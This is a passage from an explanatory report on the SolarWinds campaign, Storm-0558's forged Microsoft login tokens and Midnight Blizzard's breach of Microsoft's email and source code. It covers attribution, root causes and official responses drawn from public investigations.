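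- Azure, its cloud computing platform, where the hackers took parts of the code for "service, security, identity"
- Intune, which companies use to manage employees' phones and laptops
- Exchange, its email server software

Microsoft says the hackers took "a small subset" of the components in each case. It also says they did not reach most of its source code and never opened all the repositories for any one product.

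The hackers' search terms suggested to Microsoft that they were looking for secrets, meaning the passwords and keys that programmers sometimes leave in code by mistake. If that is right, they wanted the code mainly as a way into other systems. Microsoft forbids its programmers to store secrets in code, and it checked current and older versions of the repositories for violations. It found no "live, production credentials", a phrase that would not cover expired passwords or ones that work only on test systems.

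The hackers may also have wanted to learn how Azure's login system works, since someone who only wanted passwords could have searched the code without downloading it. The Stack described the stolen Azure code as including details of how Azure authenticates customers, or checks who they are. The group behind Operation Aurora had gone after similar code at Google. Unlike a stolen password, knowledge of how a login system works remains useful until the company changes the system. This second motive is a guess, because Microsoft did not say why the hackers had chosen these components.

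Microsoft found no evidence that the hackers had accessed customer data or the live systems that run its services, or that they had used its systems to attack anyone else. It said they had not obtained accounts with special privileges or managed to forge tokens for its corporate network. Nobody outside the company could check these findings, and Microsoft did not explain in its final update how the hackers had taken over the internal account. About three years later, they got into Microsoft's source code again by a different route.

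### FireEye

FireEye uncovered the campaign after discovering that hackers had broken into its systems, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. FireEye traced the breach to the Orion update.

The hackers had taken FireEye's "red team" tools, programs that its staff used to imitate real attackers when customers paid them to test their defences. The online chronology *FireEye News* (r-dube, 2021) lists two posts about the breach and the stolen tools that FireEye published in December 2020. Such tools could save a thief some work and mislead investigators, who might find a FireEye program on a victim's computer and be unable to tell from it alone who had used it. Misleading investigators may have been more useful than saving work to a state that could already write something like Sunburst.

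FireEye's disclosure was unusually helpful to other victims. On 13 December the company published a detailed analysis of Sunburst, with free rules for detecting it. It also told every affected organisation it knew of. The analysis covers the campaign as a whole and does not describe what the hackers did inside FireEye.

### Mimecast

Mimecast, which protects and archives email for other companies, learned of its breach in January 2021, when Microsoft told it that someone was misusing one of its certificates. Mimecast's products used the certificate to prove their identity when they connected to customers' mail in Microsoft's cloud, but the intruder was connecting from internet addresses that did not belong to Mimecast. Mimecast (2021) reported that investigators from Mandiant traced the original break-in to Sunburst.

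The hackers had therefore chained two supply-chain compromises, using SolarWinds to reach Mimecast and Mimecast to reach its customers' tenants. Those customers could have been hacked without ever installing Orion. Mimecast put their number in the low single digits, and the law firm Davis Polk's summary of a later SEC order gives it as five.

Besides taking the certificate, the hackers may have copied the encrypted passwords that American and British customers had created to link Mimecast to their own systems. They also saw some customers' contact details, along with passwords that Mimecast had stored in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. They downloaded a limited number of source code repositories.

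Mimecast believed that this code was incomplete and would not be enough to build or run any part of its service. The code could still be useful if the hackers wanted what they had apparently wanted at Microsoft, because even a fragment can contain a password or a flaw. Mimecast found no sign that the hackers had changed its code or interfered with how it builds the software it gives to customers, so they do not seem to have repeated there what they did with Orion.

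Mimecast also found no evidence that the hackers had read the email it holds for its customers. According to Davis Polk's summary, the hackers had accessed Mimecast's own email, which the company's report does not mention. In 2024 the SEC found that Mimecast had negligently minimised the incident in its public statements (*SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, 2024). The company's account is detailed and probably sound on how the break-in happened, but it may not list everything the hackers saw.

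### Other technology companies

The SEC took action against three more technology companies at the same time: Unisys, which runs computer systems for other organisations; Avaya, which sells business phone systems; and Check Point, which makes firewalls. It found that all three had played down break-ins that they learned about in 2020 and that were probably the work of the hackers behind the SolarWinds compromise. Without these orders, the public would know much less about who the victims were.

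At Malwarebytes, which makes antivirus software, the hackers misused applications that had privileged access to the company's Microsoft cloud accounts. They gained access to a limited number of internal emails, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Malwarebytes’ Office 365 tenant*. The hackers in the invented Tarnfield example used "Calendar Sync" in much the same way.

Technology companies seem to have been a favourite target. Neuberger said they made up many of the private victims, and that some made products that could be used to launch further break-ins. For this reason, she considered the campaign more than an isolated case of espionage.

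Press reports also named chipmakers and suppliers of network equipment, but only as companies that had installed the infected update, which is a much weaker claim. Sunburst would have been on their servers and may have sent the hackers the name of their network, but in most such cases the hackers did nothing further. CISA pointed out that they had not followed up at every organisation with the back door. To show that they had gone further at a particular company, investigators would need signs such as contact with the hackers' second server, additional malware or logins from unfamiliar addresses. The company could rule it out only with records going back to the spring of 2020, which some companies may no longer have had by December.

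### How sure is it that the SVR was responsible?

The United States and Britain both blamed the SVR for the intrusion on 15 April 2021. The White House said US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in that attribution. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that the SVR was responsible, and the UK government added that the overall impact on Britain was low. The two terms are not interchangeable, because "high confidence" describes how sure the agencies were of their judgment, while "highly likely" describes a probability. Neither announcement included the evidence.

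Security companies were slower to say who was responsible. In January 2021, CrowdStrike declined to link the malware to any known group. FireEye had also avoided doing so. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Treasury, Commerce Depts. Hacked Through SolarWinds Compromise* (2020) at first wrongly reported that FireEye blamed APT29, the SVR's hackers, and now carries a correction. FireEye's analysts did not make the link to APT29 until May 2022.

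The hackers left few of the clues that investigators normally compare. One of their programs shared no code with any malware FireEye had seen before. They often set up separate servers for each victim, so that one break-in would not lead investigators to another. CrowdStrike thought the hackers had probably also cleaned up Sunburst's source code before using it, since it contained no programmers' comments and only generic names.

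The patience, cost and choice of victims all suggest a state. Neuberger noted that several of the breached agencies were of great interest to foreign intelligence, and an earlier joint statement by US agencies, quoted by TechTarget, had called the campaign "an intelligence gathering effort". But many states would want access to the US Treasury's email, so the choice of victims does not show which one was responsible. The case against the SVR rests mainly on secret intelligence. American and British agencies share much of this intelligence, so they may not have reached their conclusions independently. FireEye's later judgment adds some support, although it came a year after the governments announced theirs. The attribution is probably right, but outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

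Russia denied any connection as soon as the story broke in December 2020. In May 2021, the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, told the BBC that the accusations were "like a bad detective novel", according to RFE/RL's *SVR Chief Denies Russia Was Behind Solarwinds Cyberattack*. Naryshkin said he would be "flattered" if his agency had done it, but that he could not take credit for other people's creative achievements. He suggested that the methods resembled those of American and British intelligence.

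## How did a stolen Microsoft key open government mailboxes?

In the SolarWinds campaign, the hackers could forge an organisation's login tokens only after stealing that organisation's signing key. In 2023 a different group forged tokens with a key that belonged to Microsoft. That key could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for companies and governments. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 and renamed it Antique Typhoon in August 2024.

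The fullest account comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which spoke to 20 organisations, including Microsoft, several victims and Microsoft's main cloud competitors. Microsoft cooperated fully, but neither the company nor the board could determine how the hackers got the key.

### Whose mail did the hackers read?

According to the board, Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts, mostly belonging to people likely to be connected with those organisations. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary; Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China; and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia. The hackers could read some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

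US officials said none of the stolen data was classified, according to a report carried by Fortune (2023), but it could still have been very useful. The hackers struck shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing in June 2023, and the State Department found that they had targeted the accounts of people preparing the trip.

The victims outside the United States included four government bodies, three private organisations and four educational institutions. The board doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether the hackers also wanted company technology. The victims it does name dealt with diplomacy, trade and defence.

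These totals are probably close to the truth. Microsoft no longer used the stolen key, so it could treat any recent token signed with that key as a forgery and search its logs for others like it. Microsoft (2023) initially put the number of organisations at about 25.

The start date is less certain. Microsoft gave it as 15 May 2023, but the board heard that the break-ins may have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The discovery came about 30 days after 15 May, so the date may only mark where the logs begin. However, 15 May is also when Microsoft first saw the servers the group had set up to use its forged tokens.

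Storm-0558 could have read far more mail than it did. Microsoft thinks the hackers limited themselves to reduce the risk of discovery, much as the SolarWinds hackers gave up access to most of the networks they could have entered.

### A key that Microsoft kept too long

A signing key of this type has two halves. Microsoft keeps the private half secret and uses it to sign tokens. It publishes the public half, which others can use to check signatures but not to create them.

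Microsoft ran separate login systems for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, and for organisations. It replaced the signing keys automatically in the newer business system, but staff replaced them by hand, and infrequently, in the consumer system, which it had designed more than 20 years earlier. Regular replacement matters because a stolen key becomes useless once the company stops trusting it.

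Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 consumer key in March 2021, but delayed this because it had trouble strengthening the consumer system. After a manual key replacement led to a major cloud outage that year, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. The board found that the company had no automatic alert to tell the responsible staff that a key was getting old.

*Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers identified the stolen key by comparing old copies of Microsoft's public key lists in the Internet Archive. One key had disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023, and its fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. Its certificate had expired on 4 April 2021. Microsoft called the key "inactive", meaning that the company no longer signed with it, but Microsoft's systems still trusted signatures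 made with the key more than two years after the certificate expired.

In *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) objected that Microsoft's cloud had accepted an expired key, and that the key should never have left its hardware security module, a protected device that signs data without revealing the key. The board later recommended these modules too, but accepted that they may not be practical for systems as large as Microsoft's.

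### One forged token, step by step

Suppose the hackers want to read the mail of Dana Whitlock, a fictional official at the US Commerce Department. They know Whitlock's email address but not the password.

They write the text of a token that names Whitlock as the user, Outlook as the service and the department's business login as the system that checked Whitlock's identity. Then they sign the text with the private half of the 2016 key. They can do all this on their own computer, so Microsoft's login system has no record of it.

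Next, the attackers send the token to Outlook Web Access, the version of Outlook that runs in a browser. The mail system looks up the public half of the key on Microsoft's list and uses it to check the signature. The signature is valid, so the system accepts the token.

The next check should have stopped the forged token. Microsoft's list shows which login system each key belongs to. The 2016 key belonged to the consumer system, but the token was labeled as coming from the business system. The mail system would have detected the forgery if it had compared the two, but it did not.

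The missing check resulted from a misunderstanding. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing consumer and business keys in one shared list, because customers wanted programs that worked with both kinds of account. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company updated its instructions to explain which keys were valid for which accounts, but did not add the check to the ready-made code that programmers used to verify signatures. When the mail team switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that this code performed every necessary check.

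A second flaw let the hackers keep renewing their access. Once the mail system had accepted the forged token, they could request an access token, which opened the mailbox itself. According to Microsoft (2023), they could then exchange that access token for a new one whenever they liked, when the system should have required a token from one of the two login systems each time. Their scripts used these access tokens to download Whitlock's messages, attachments and folder lists, and could send the traffic through other computers to hide its origin.

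Four checks could have been relevant to Whitlock's token:

| Check | Correct result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signature match a key on the list? | Yes | The token passed |
| Is the key still in date? | No, it expired in 2021 | Microsoft still trusted the key |
| May this key sign for business accounts? | No, it is a consumer key | The mail system did not check |
| Did Microsoft issue this token? | No | The mail system did not check |

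The third check would have protected Whitlock and everyone else with a business account, but not the owners of the personal accounts, since a consumer key was the right kind of key for those accounts. Retiring the key on time would have protected both groups.

### What else could the key open?

Wiz concluded that the hackers could also have used the key to forge tokens for Microsoft's file storage, its Teams chat service, and other companies' programs that let people log in with a personal Microsoft account. Programs that accepted only one organisation's accounts were safe. Most of the others did not keep logs detailed enough for their owners to tell whether anyone had used a forged token.

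Microsoft told Channel Futures that the attacks Wiz described were "hypothetical attack scenarios" and that it had not seen them happen. This does not contradict Wiz, which was describing what the key made possible. The board agreed with Wiz that the key could have opened other services, but reported that Microsoft was confident, from its logs and from tracking the group directly, that the hackers had used it only for email.

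### The alert that caught them

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi".

The rule relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to messages in a mailbox. Microsoft provided this log only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. The State Department had bought the licence and spent three years learning what normal access looked like. It had listed the programs that usually opened its mailboxes, so it could set an alert for anything unfamiliar. Few if any of the other victims had this log.

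The department could easily have dismissed the alerts, because the activity might have been normal and Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before. Staff rated the alerts only moderately serious but investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The board points out that buying the log would not have been enough by itself, because few organisations studied it closely and smaller ones would struggle to do so.

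Experts from the US cybersecurity agency CISA later imitated the hackers' method of copying mail and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in this log. Other victims might therefore also have detected the hackers if they had paid for the log and monitored it.

### Ten days of looking in the wrong place

Microsoft recognised Storm-0558 from the group's servers and past methods, but at first it wrongly assumed that malware on the victims' devices was stealing real tokens. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the British victims' devices as it could, especially Apple ones. The devices turned out to have nothing to do with the break-in.

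Microsoft's analysts then noticed that the hackers' access did not match any login token in the company's records. On 26 June they found that someone was signing tokens with the 2016 consumer key. The next day Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency level.

The board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, two days before the discovery. Microsoft gives a more plausible timeline, in which it stopped exchanging old tokens for new ones on 26 June, blocked the key for business mail on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked the remaining tokens for personal accounts on 3 July.

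Victims without the expensive licence could do little to investigate. Microsoft switched on the extra log for them, but it could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed that the hackers were already inside on 6 June.

Congressman Don Bacon, who belongs to a group of lawmakers concerned with Taiwan, received an email from Microsoft telling him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. He learned that hackers had been reading his personal mail only about a month later, when the FBI told him. Other victims had dismissed Microsoft's warnings as spam, and the FBI decided to notify every account owner it could identify.

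### How did the hackers get the key?

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it and that someone broke the encryption with a quantum computer. It assigned a team to each hypothesis to try to show how the theft could have happened, that it could no longer happen, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. The work was still going on nine months later, when the board finished its report.

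In September 2023 Microsoft published an apparent explanation. It said the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a copy of what a program had in memory when it failed. A software fault had left the key in the dump, which should have excluded it. Staff then moved the file from the isolated network to an ordinary office network, where engineers study crashes. Microsoft's scanners missed the key in both places. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who could open files on the office network. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this "the most probable mechanism".

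Outside researchers had doubts about Microsoft's explanation from the start. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised the company for its openness but said the explanation "raises as many questions as it answers".

Soon after publishing the explanation, Microsoft realised that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November 2023, but did not correct the public version until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not properly judge their own risk.

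The correction weakened more than one step of Microsoft's account. Microsoft now said that the software fault had affected whether a crash dump could leave the isolated network, not whether the dump could contain the key. It had also called moving such files standard practice, when it meant only that its rules had not forbidden it. The sequence of events Microsoft described could have happened, but there is no evidence that it did. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still a broader version, in which the key left the secure system through some operational error and the hackers found it through the engineer's account.

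Because the cause is unknown, it is unclear whether the hackers could repeat the attack. Microsoft had some reason to think they couldn't. It replaced every consumer signing key that had been in use, moved the new ones to better protected storage and saw Storm-0558 return to phishing almost immediately. The hackers also tried and failed to make new tokens with the cancelled key. They probably wouldn't have tried if they'd had another key that worked. But they might have kept a second key in reserve, and the board considered it unresolved whether they had taken other keys or sensitive data.

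### The engineer from Affirmed Networks

The engineer in Microsoft's hypothesis came from Affirmed Networks, a maker of software for 5G mobile networks that Microsoft finished buying in April 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 targeted the engineer for their knowledge of 5G and had already infected their device by then. If so, the hackers were probably after telecommunications technology at first and reached Microsoft by luck.

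After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a company login, which the engineer used on the infected device. The hackers copied a token from the device and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer. They had access between April and August 2021 and opened various internal documents. Microsoft judged that they were looking for information about how it managed Azure and handled logins.

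Microsoft told the board that this intrusion was probably connected to the theft of the key. It had no direct evidence of a connection and relied mainly on the fact that it knew of no other time when Storm-0558 had been inside its network. The hackers' interest in login systems fits the theory, but the argument assumes that Microsoft noticed every intrusion by a group that is good at hiding. Microsoft had connected the engineer's device to its network without noticing that the device was infected.

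The dates neither confirm nor rule out the connection. The key had existed since 2016, so someone could have stolen it years before the engineer joined Microsoft. If the hackers did take it in 2021, they could not have used it on business mail until 2022, when Microsoft's mail system began to accept consumer keys for business accounts. That might explain part of the two-year gap. Microsoft doesn't know when the hackers discovered that the key worked on business accounts, but thinks they may have found out by trial and error.

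In August 2023, Schneier speculated that the theft had another origin: "this all traces back to SolarWinds". He noted that Chinese hackers had used a different flaw in SolarWinds software, and that the Russian hackers had seen Microsoft's source code. The board's report contains nothing to support his theory.

### The board's verdict on Microsoft

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It argued that any of several ordinary precautions would have stopped or limited it. If Microsoft had continued to replace its consumer keys, or had received an alert about old ones, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. If the mail system had rejected consumer keys for business accounts, the key could not have opened mailboxes at the State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft might have discovered the forgeries itself if it had looked for tokens that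 its systems had not produced.

To find out whether such precautions were realistic, the board asked other cloud providers what they did:

| Provider | How it protected logins |
|---|---|
| Google | Recorded tokens in a database when it issued them, as far as possible, so that it could recognise a forgery; replaced keys automatically where it could |
| Amazon Web Services | Gave each user separate keys and had every request signed so that the signature authorised only that action |
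| Oracle | Required each tenant to have its own pair of keys for signing requests |
| Microsoft, before the intrusion | Used a single key for all consumer accounts, which also worked for business accounts because of the flaw |

Google told the board that it had rebuilt its login system in response to Operation Aurora, and the board found that other providers had responded too. The board criticised Microsoft for not doing enough to modernise its older systems against the same danger.

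The comparison has limits. The board learned about these systems in meetings with the companies that run them, all of which compete with Microsoft, and did not investigate them as closely as it investigated Microsoft. It also says only that at least one major provider used each practice it recommended, so no company necessarily used them all. But the comparison does show that the technology was available, and Microsoft itself had already automated key replacement for business accounts.

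The board went further and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", reasoning that the company's decisions, taken together, showed it gave too little priority to security and risk management. Its best example is from 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing keys to reduce the risk of another outage and accepted a greater risk of theft. The board also cited a separate Russian break-in that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, but this is weaker support because the board had not investigated it.

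The board made 25 recommendations, some for Microsoft and others for cloud providers in general or the US government. The main ones for companies were:

- Microsoft's chief executive and directors should publish a plan for security reforms, with dates, and consider delaying new features until the company has made substantial improvements.
- Cloud providers should give customers logs of all access to their data at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months.
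- Providers should log all access to their signing keys, and keep those records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires.
- Providers should promptly correct public statements that turn out to be wrong.

The third recommendation would have addressed the main gap in this case, the lack of a complete record of who had accessed the 2016 key. With that record, Microsoft might have been able to rule out most of its 46 hypotheses.

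Microsoft had announced a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the board was still at work. It had also recently stopped reserving detailed logs for customers with the more expensive licence. Rob Joyce of the NSA, a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen "significant effort by Microsoft" to replace outdated technology and improve its security.

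### How strong is the case against China?

In July 2023 Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the hacking group, which it called Storm-0558, was based in China and had aims consistent with espionage. It noted that the group worked mostly on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Chinese time. The group had previously targeted mainly American and European government bodies and people connected with Taiwan or with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China.

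The US government did not publicly name a culprit at first. A State Department spokesperson said officials had not made a public determination, Courthouse News reported, but Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed "Chinese intelligence". China dismissed the accusation as "disinformation", according to The New York Sun's *Communist China Deflects Accusations of Hacking Emails of Commerce Secretary* (2023).

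By March 2024 the board was describing the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. It cited several sources but did not identify all of them. Microsoft had also come to see the operation as an attempt to meet China's intelligence needs. The choice of victims supports that view, since few others would have had as much use for the mail of officials preparing for talks in Beijing.

### The link to the Aurora hackers

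After Microsoft disclosed the intrusion, Google's threat researchers connected Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora. The board's summary says that "industry links" Storm-0558 to Aurora, and the board later treats the hackers of 2009 and 2023 as the same group. But its detailed account says only that Google had linked "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the group responsible for Aurora and for the theft from RSA.

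The board doesn't explain whether an "entity" is a person, a company or something else, and the strength of the link depends heavily on the answer. A company that worked on both operations would be better evidence of a lasting organisation than one hacker who took part in both, because the hacker could have changed employers in the intervening 14 years.

Google was a victim of Aurora and may know those hackers better than anyone else, so its judgment deserves some weight. The similar methods are weaker evidence. Storm-0558 and the Aurora group both went after information about login systems, but the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign apparently did too, and nobody suggests they were the Aurora group.

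## How did Midnight Blizzard get from a test account to Microsoft's source code?

In late November 2023, while the Cyber Safety Review Board was still investigating the stolen key, a different group started guessing passwords at Microsoft. Microsoft identified the group as Midnight Blizzard, the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign, in which they had already taken some of the company's code. This time they guessed the password of an old test account, used the account to reach senior executives' email, and used information from those emails to get into source code.

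Almost all the public information about the break-in comes from Microsoft, which published two short statements, a technical account and a few paragraphs in its filings to investors.

### Guessing the password

The account was in a tenant that Microsoft had once set up for testing. The account had no multifactor authentication, a second check at login, so anyone with the password could get in.

A password spray can be detected if it causes a wave of failed logins. In its technical account of 25 January, Microsoft (2024) wrote that the hackers avoided this by making only a few attempts on a limited number of accounts. They also used residential proxies, which relay traffic through internet addresses shared with ordinary users. The addresses changed so often that a list of suspicious ones would have done little to help detect the hackers.

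At a hearing in June 2024, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that basic security tools would have stopped the intrusion if Microsoft had switched them on (Miller, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2024). Microsoft had more or less conceded this in January, when it wrote that company rules would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today. It had not applied those rules to all its older systems, and it promised to start doing so even where this disrupted its business.

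### Why a test system could reach corporate mail

Companies usually separate test systems from the ones their staff work on, so that a break-in at one does not spread to the other. In *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier called the breach "nutty" and asked how a test account could have had access to executives' mail.

Midnight Blizzard moved beyond the test tenant through an OAuth application. The application belonged to that tenant but also had extensive permissions in the one Microsoft's employees use. Microsoft did not explain who had granted these permissions or why a test application needed them.

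In *Microsoft Breach*, Andy Robbins (2024) of the security company SpecterOps describes how the link worked. An application that works in several tenants has one registration, in its home tenant, and a separate account in each of the other tenants that have let it in. The accounts hold the application's permissions, but a password added to the registration works for all of them. Anyone who can add a password to the registration can therefore log in to the other tenants as the application and use the permissions it has there.

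Other software companies use the same arrangement for programs that help customers manage their tenants. This is dangerous because an application's home tenant may be much easier to break into than the tenants that trust the application. At Microsoft, a forgotten test tenant held credentials that gave access to the main corporate network.

From there, the hackers reached the mail in five steps:

1. They took over the old test application. Robbins thinks they did this by adding their own password to its registration.
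2. They created more OAuth applications, which they controlled from the start.
3. They created a new user in Microsoft's corporate tenant and used it to approve the new applications there.
4. They used the old application to give the new ones a permission called "full_access_as_app", which opens mailboxes.
5. They logged in to Exchange Online as the new applications and copied emails.

Like "Calendar Sync" in the Tarnfield example, the new applications would have kept working even if Microsoft had changed the test account's password.

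The new user could not approve permissions that it did not have itself, so the old application must have granted the mailbox permission in the fourth step. Only an application with one of a few top-level privileges can do this. Robbins concluded that the hackers could have opened any employee's mailbox and had full control of the corporate tenant.

Microsoft reported that the hackers had read "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts. This is consistent with Robbins's account, which describes what the hackers could have done, as Wiz's did in the case of the stolen key. SpecterOps makes tools for finding this kind of weakness, so it has some interest in making the problem look serious. But Robbins started from Microsoft's own description and from rules about permissions that other specialists can check. The least certain part of his account is which privilege the old application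 had, and he presents that as a guess.

Microsoft also said that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products. That seems right in a narrow sense, since the permissions worked as designed. But it is not very reassuring for customers, because Microsoft designed the system and still failed to notice a dangerous setting in its own tenant.

### What the hackers were looking for

The hackers read the email of senior leaders and staff in the cybersecurity, legal and other departments, and took some emails and attached documents. In its first public statement, on 19 January, Microsoft (2024) said the hackers were initially looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. A Reuters report carried by Rappler said they targeted researchers who had been investigating the group.

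Microsoft tracks these hackers across its customers' networks and warns the people they attack. If the hackers knew which of their servers and methods Microsoft could recognise, they could replace those and keep the rest. The Aurora hackers may have had a similar purpose when they reportedly opened Google's database of surveillance orders.

Microsoft did not explain how it inferred the hackers' aim. It may have seen what they searched for, as it had after the SolarWinds campaign. The word "initially" in the statement leaves open what they looked for afterwards.

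Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, up to seven weeks after it began. Investigators found the hackers' activity in the logs of Exchange Web Services, which programs use to read mail. By contrast, a customer had alerted Microsoft to the Storm-0558 intrusion. Microsoft cut off Midnight Blizzard's access to the mailboxes on about 13 January, according to a filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024).

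Microsoft attributed the intrusion to Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to Russia's SVR, without giving a level of confidence. It cited its "extensive knowledge" of the group and described the intruders' methods, but did not publish the evidence that had identified them. The misuse of OAuth applications fits the group's earlier operations, though other hackers can do the same. The intruders' search for information on Midnight Blizzard is a better clue, since few others would have started there. A rival intelligence service might have, but nobody has suggested that one was responsible. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also blamed the group and called it Russian and state-sponsored. By late June 2024 the Russian government had not responded to the accusation, according to Reuters.

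### From the mailboxes to the source code

The hackers could continue after losing access to the mailboxes because they had already copied emails that contained passwords and other secrets. The Associated Press, as quoted by Tenable, reported that the secrets included certificates and authentication keys. A copied password works until someone changes it, so Microsoft had to find the secrets in the stolen emails and get the owners to replace them before the hackers could use them.

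On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) announced that the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to try to get into other systems, and had gained access to some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft did not say which secrets had let them in.

The hackers also kept guessing passwords. Microsoft wrote that in February they had increased some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, by as much as tenfold over an already large volume in January. It did not say whether any of these new attempts had worked. Microsoft thought the hackers might be using the stolen mail to build up a picture of areas to attack.

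### Did they reach AI systems?

Microsoft's first statement said there was no evidence that the hackers had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. Seven weeks later, Microsoft announced that they had accessed source code. It has not repeated the claim about AI systems in its later accounts of the breach. Microsoft discussed the breach again in the *Risk Factors* section of its annual report for the year to June 2025.

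| | 19 January 2024 | 8 March 2024 | Annual report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | No evidence of access | Hackers entered some repositories | Hackers entered some repositories |
| AI systems | No evidence of access | No mention | No mention in its account of the breach |
| Customers | No evidence of access to their environments | No evidence of a breach of customer-facing systems hosted by Microsoft | The attack affected customers |
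| The hackers | Lost access to the mailboxes around 13 January | Attack still going on | "Could continue to utilize" what they took |

The first two statements could both be true. Microsoft made the first one a week after detecting the hackers, and qualified it with "to date". In March it referred to evidence from "recent weeks", so the hackers may have entered the repositories only after 19 January, or they may have been there earlier without Microsoft noticing. The company has not said when they first gained access.

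This makes it hard to know whether the hackers reached Microsoft's AI systems. Microsoft gave its assurance about those systems at the same early stage of the investigation as its assurance about source code, and it has since neither confirmed nor withdrawn the one about AI systems. It may have said nothing more because investigators found nothing to report. But the repositories and "internal systems" that the hackers entered could have included some that Microsoft uses to develop AI. There is no public evidence that the hackers took any AI technology, but Microsoft has published too little to rule it out.

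Microsoft has also not disclosed which products the code belonged to, how much of it the hackers saw, or whether they copied it. After the SolarWinds campaign, it did name the three products involved and describe what the hackers had searched for. Its formal notice to investors of 8 March was vaguer than its public statement of the same day. The notice said the hackers had used stolen information "to gain, or attempt to gain" access to the code, which left it unclear whether they had succeeded, but the 2025 annual report confirms that they had.

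Elsewhere in that report, Microsoft says that if its source code leaked, competitors might copy its products, the company might lose legal protection for its trade secrets, and its security risks would increase. Only the last of these seems likely to matter much to a spy agency.

### The customers' passwords

Some of the secrets in the stolen mail belonged to Microsoft's customers, who had emailed them to the company. For example, an administrator asking for help with a broken system might include its login. The hackers could then try that login on the customer's systems.

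US government agencies were among these customers. CISA responded with an emergency directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must obey. CISA (2024) published it on 11 April, but the agencies must have received it earlier, because their first progress reports were due on 8 April. The directive, *ED 24-02*, called the theft of the correspondence "a grave and unacceptable risk".

The order applied to every civilian agency whose mail with Microsoft the hackers were known to have taken. Each had to:

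- replace any password, token or key that the hackers might have, starting immediately
- check the login records of the accounts concerned for signs of misuse, by 30 April
- find the full text of its correspondence with the affected Microsoft accounts and assess the possible damage, by the same date

Agencies needed Microsoft's help for this because only Microsoft knew which of its employees' mailboxes the hackers had opened. Microsoft agreed to give agencies details of the stolen emails that contained secrets, and to provide details of the rest of the federal correspondence if a joint government task force asked for them.

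CISA did not publish the number of agencies, and the order did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. CISA warned that organisations outside the government might be affected too.

The best-documented case is the Department of Veterans Affairs. Officials told Bloomberg that the hackers used one stolen login to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account and stayed for one second. The officials thought the hackers were checking whether the login worked and probably meant to return (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024, *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up*). The department changed its logins and found no sign that the hackers had taken anything more.

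That one-second visit took place around January, but Microsoft did not notify the department until March. The hackers were therefore trying customers' passwords at about the time Microsoft discovered the intrusion, or soon after, and at least one worked. This is consistent with Microsoft's claim that it had found no breach of the customer-facing systems it hosts, because the hackers used one customer's own login to enter that customer's area rather than breaking into the service as a whole.

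Gorrivan and colleagues name two more federal victims. The US Agency for Global Media, which provides news in countries that restrict the press, said the hackers might have stolen some of its data, though nothing sensitive. The Peace Corps said it had fixed the weakness after hearing from Microsoft. Bloomberg had also reported that the breach exposed more than a dozen state agencies and public universities in Texas.

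In June 2024, more than five months after first announcing the breach, Microsoft was still telling some customers for the first time that the hackers had read their emails. It sent them a link to a secure website where they could review the stolen messages. According to Bloomberg's *More Microsoft Customers Learn Russian Hackers Saw Their Emails* (2024), some recipients asked on Reddit whether the notice was a phishing attempt. Some recipients of Microsoft's warnings about Storm-0558 had suspected the same a year earlier.

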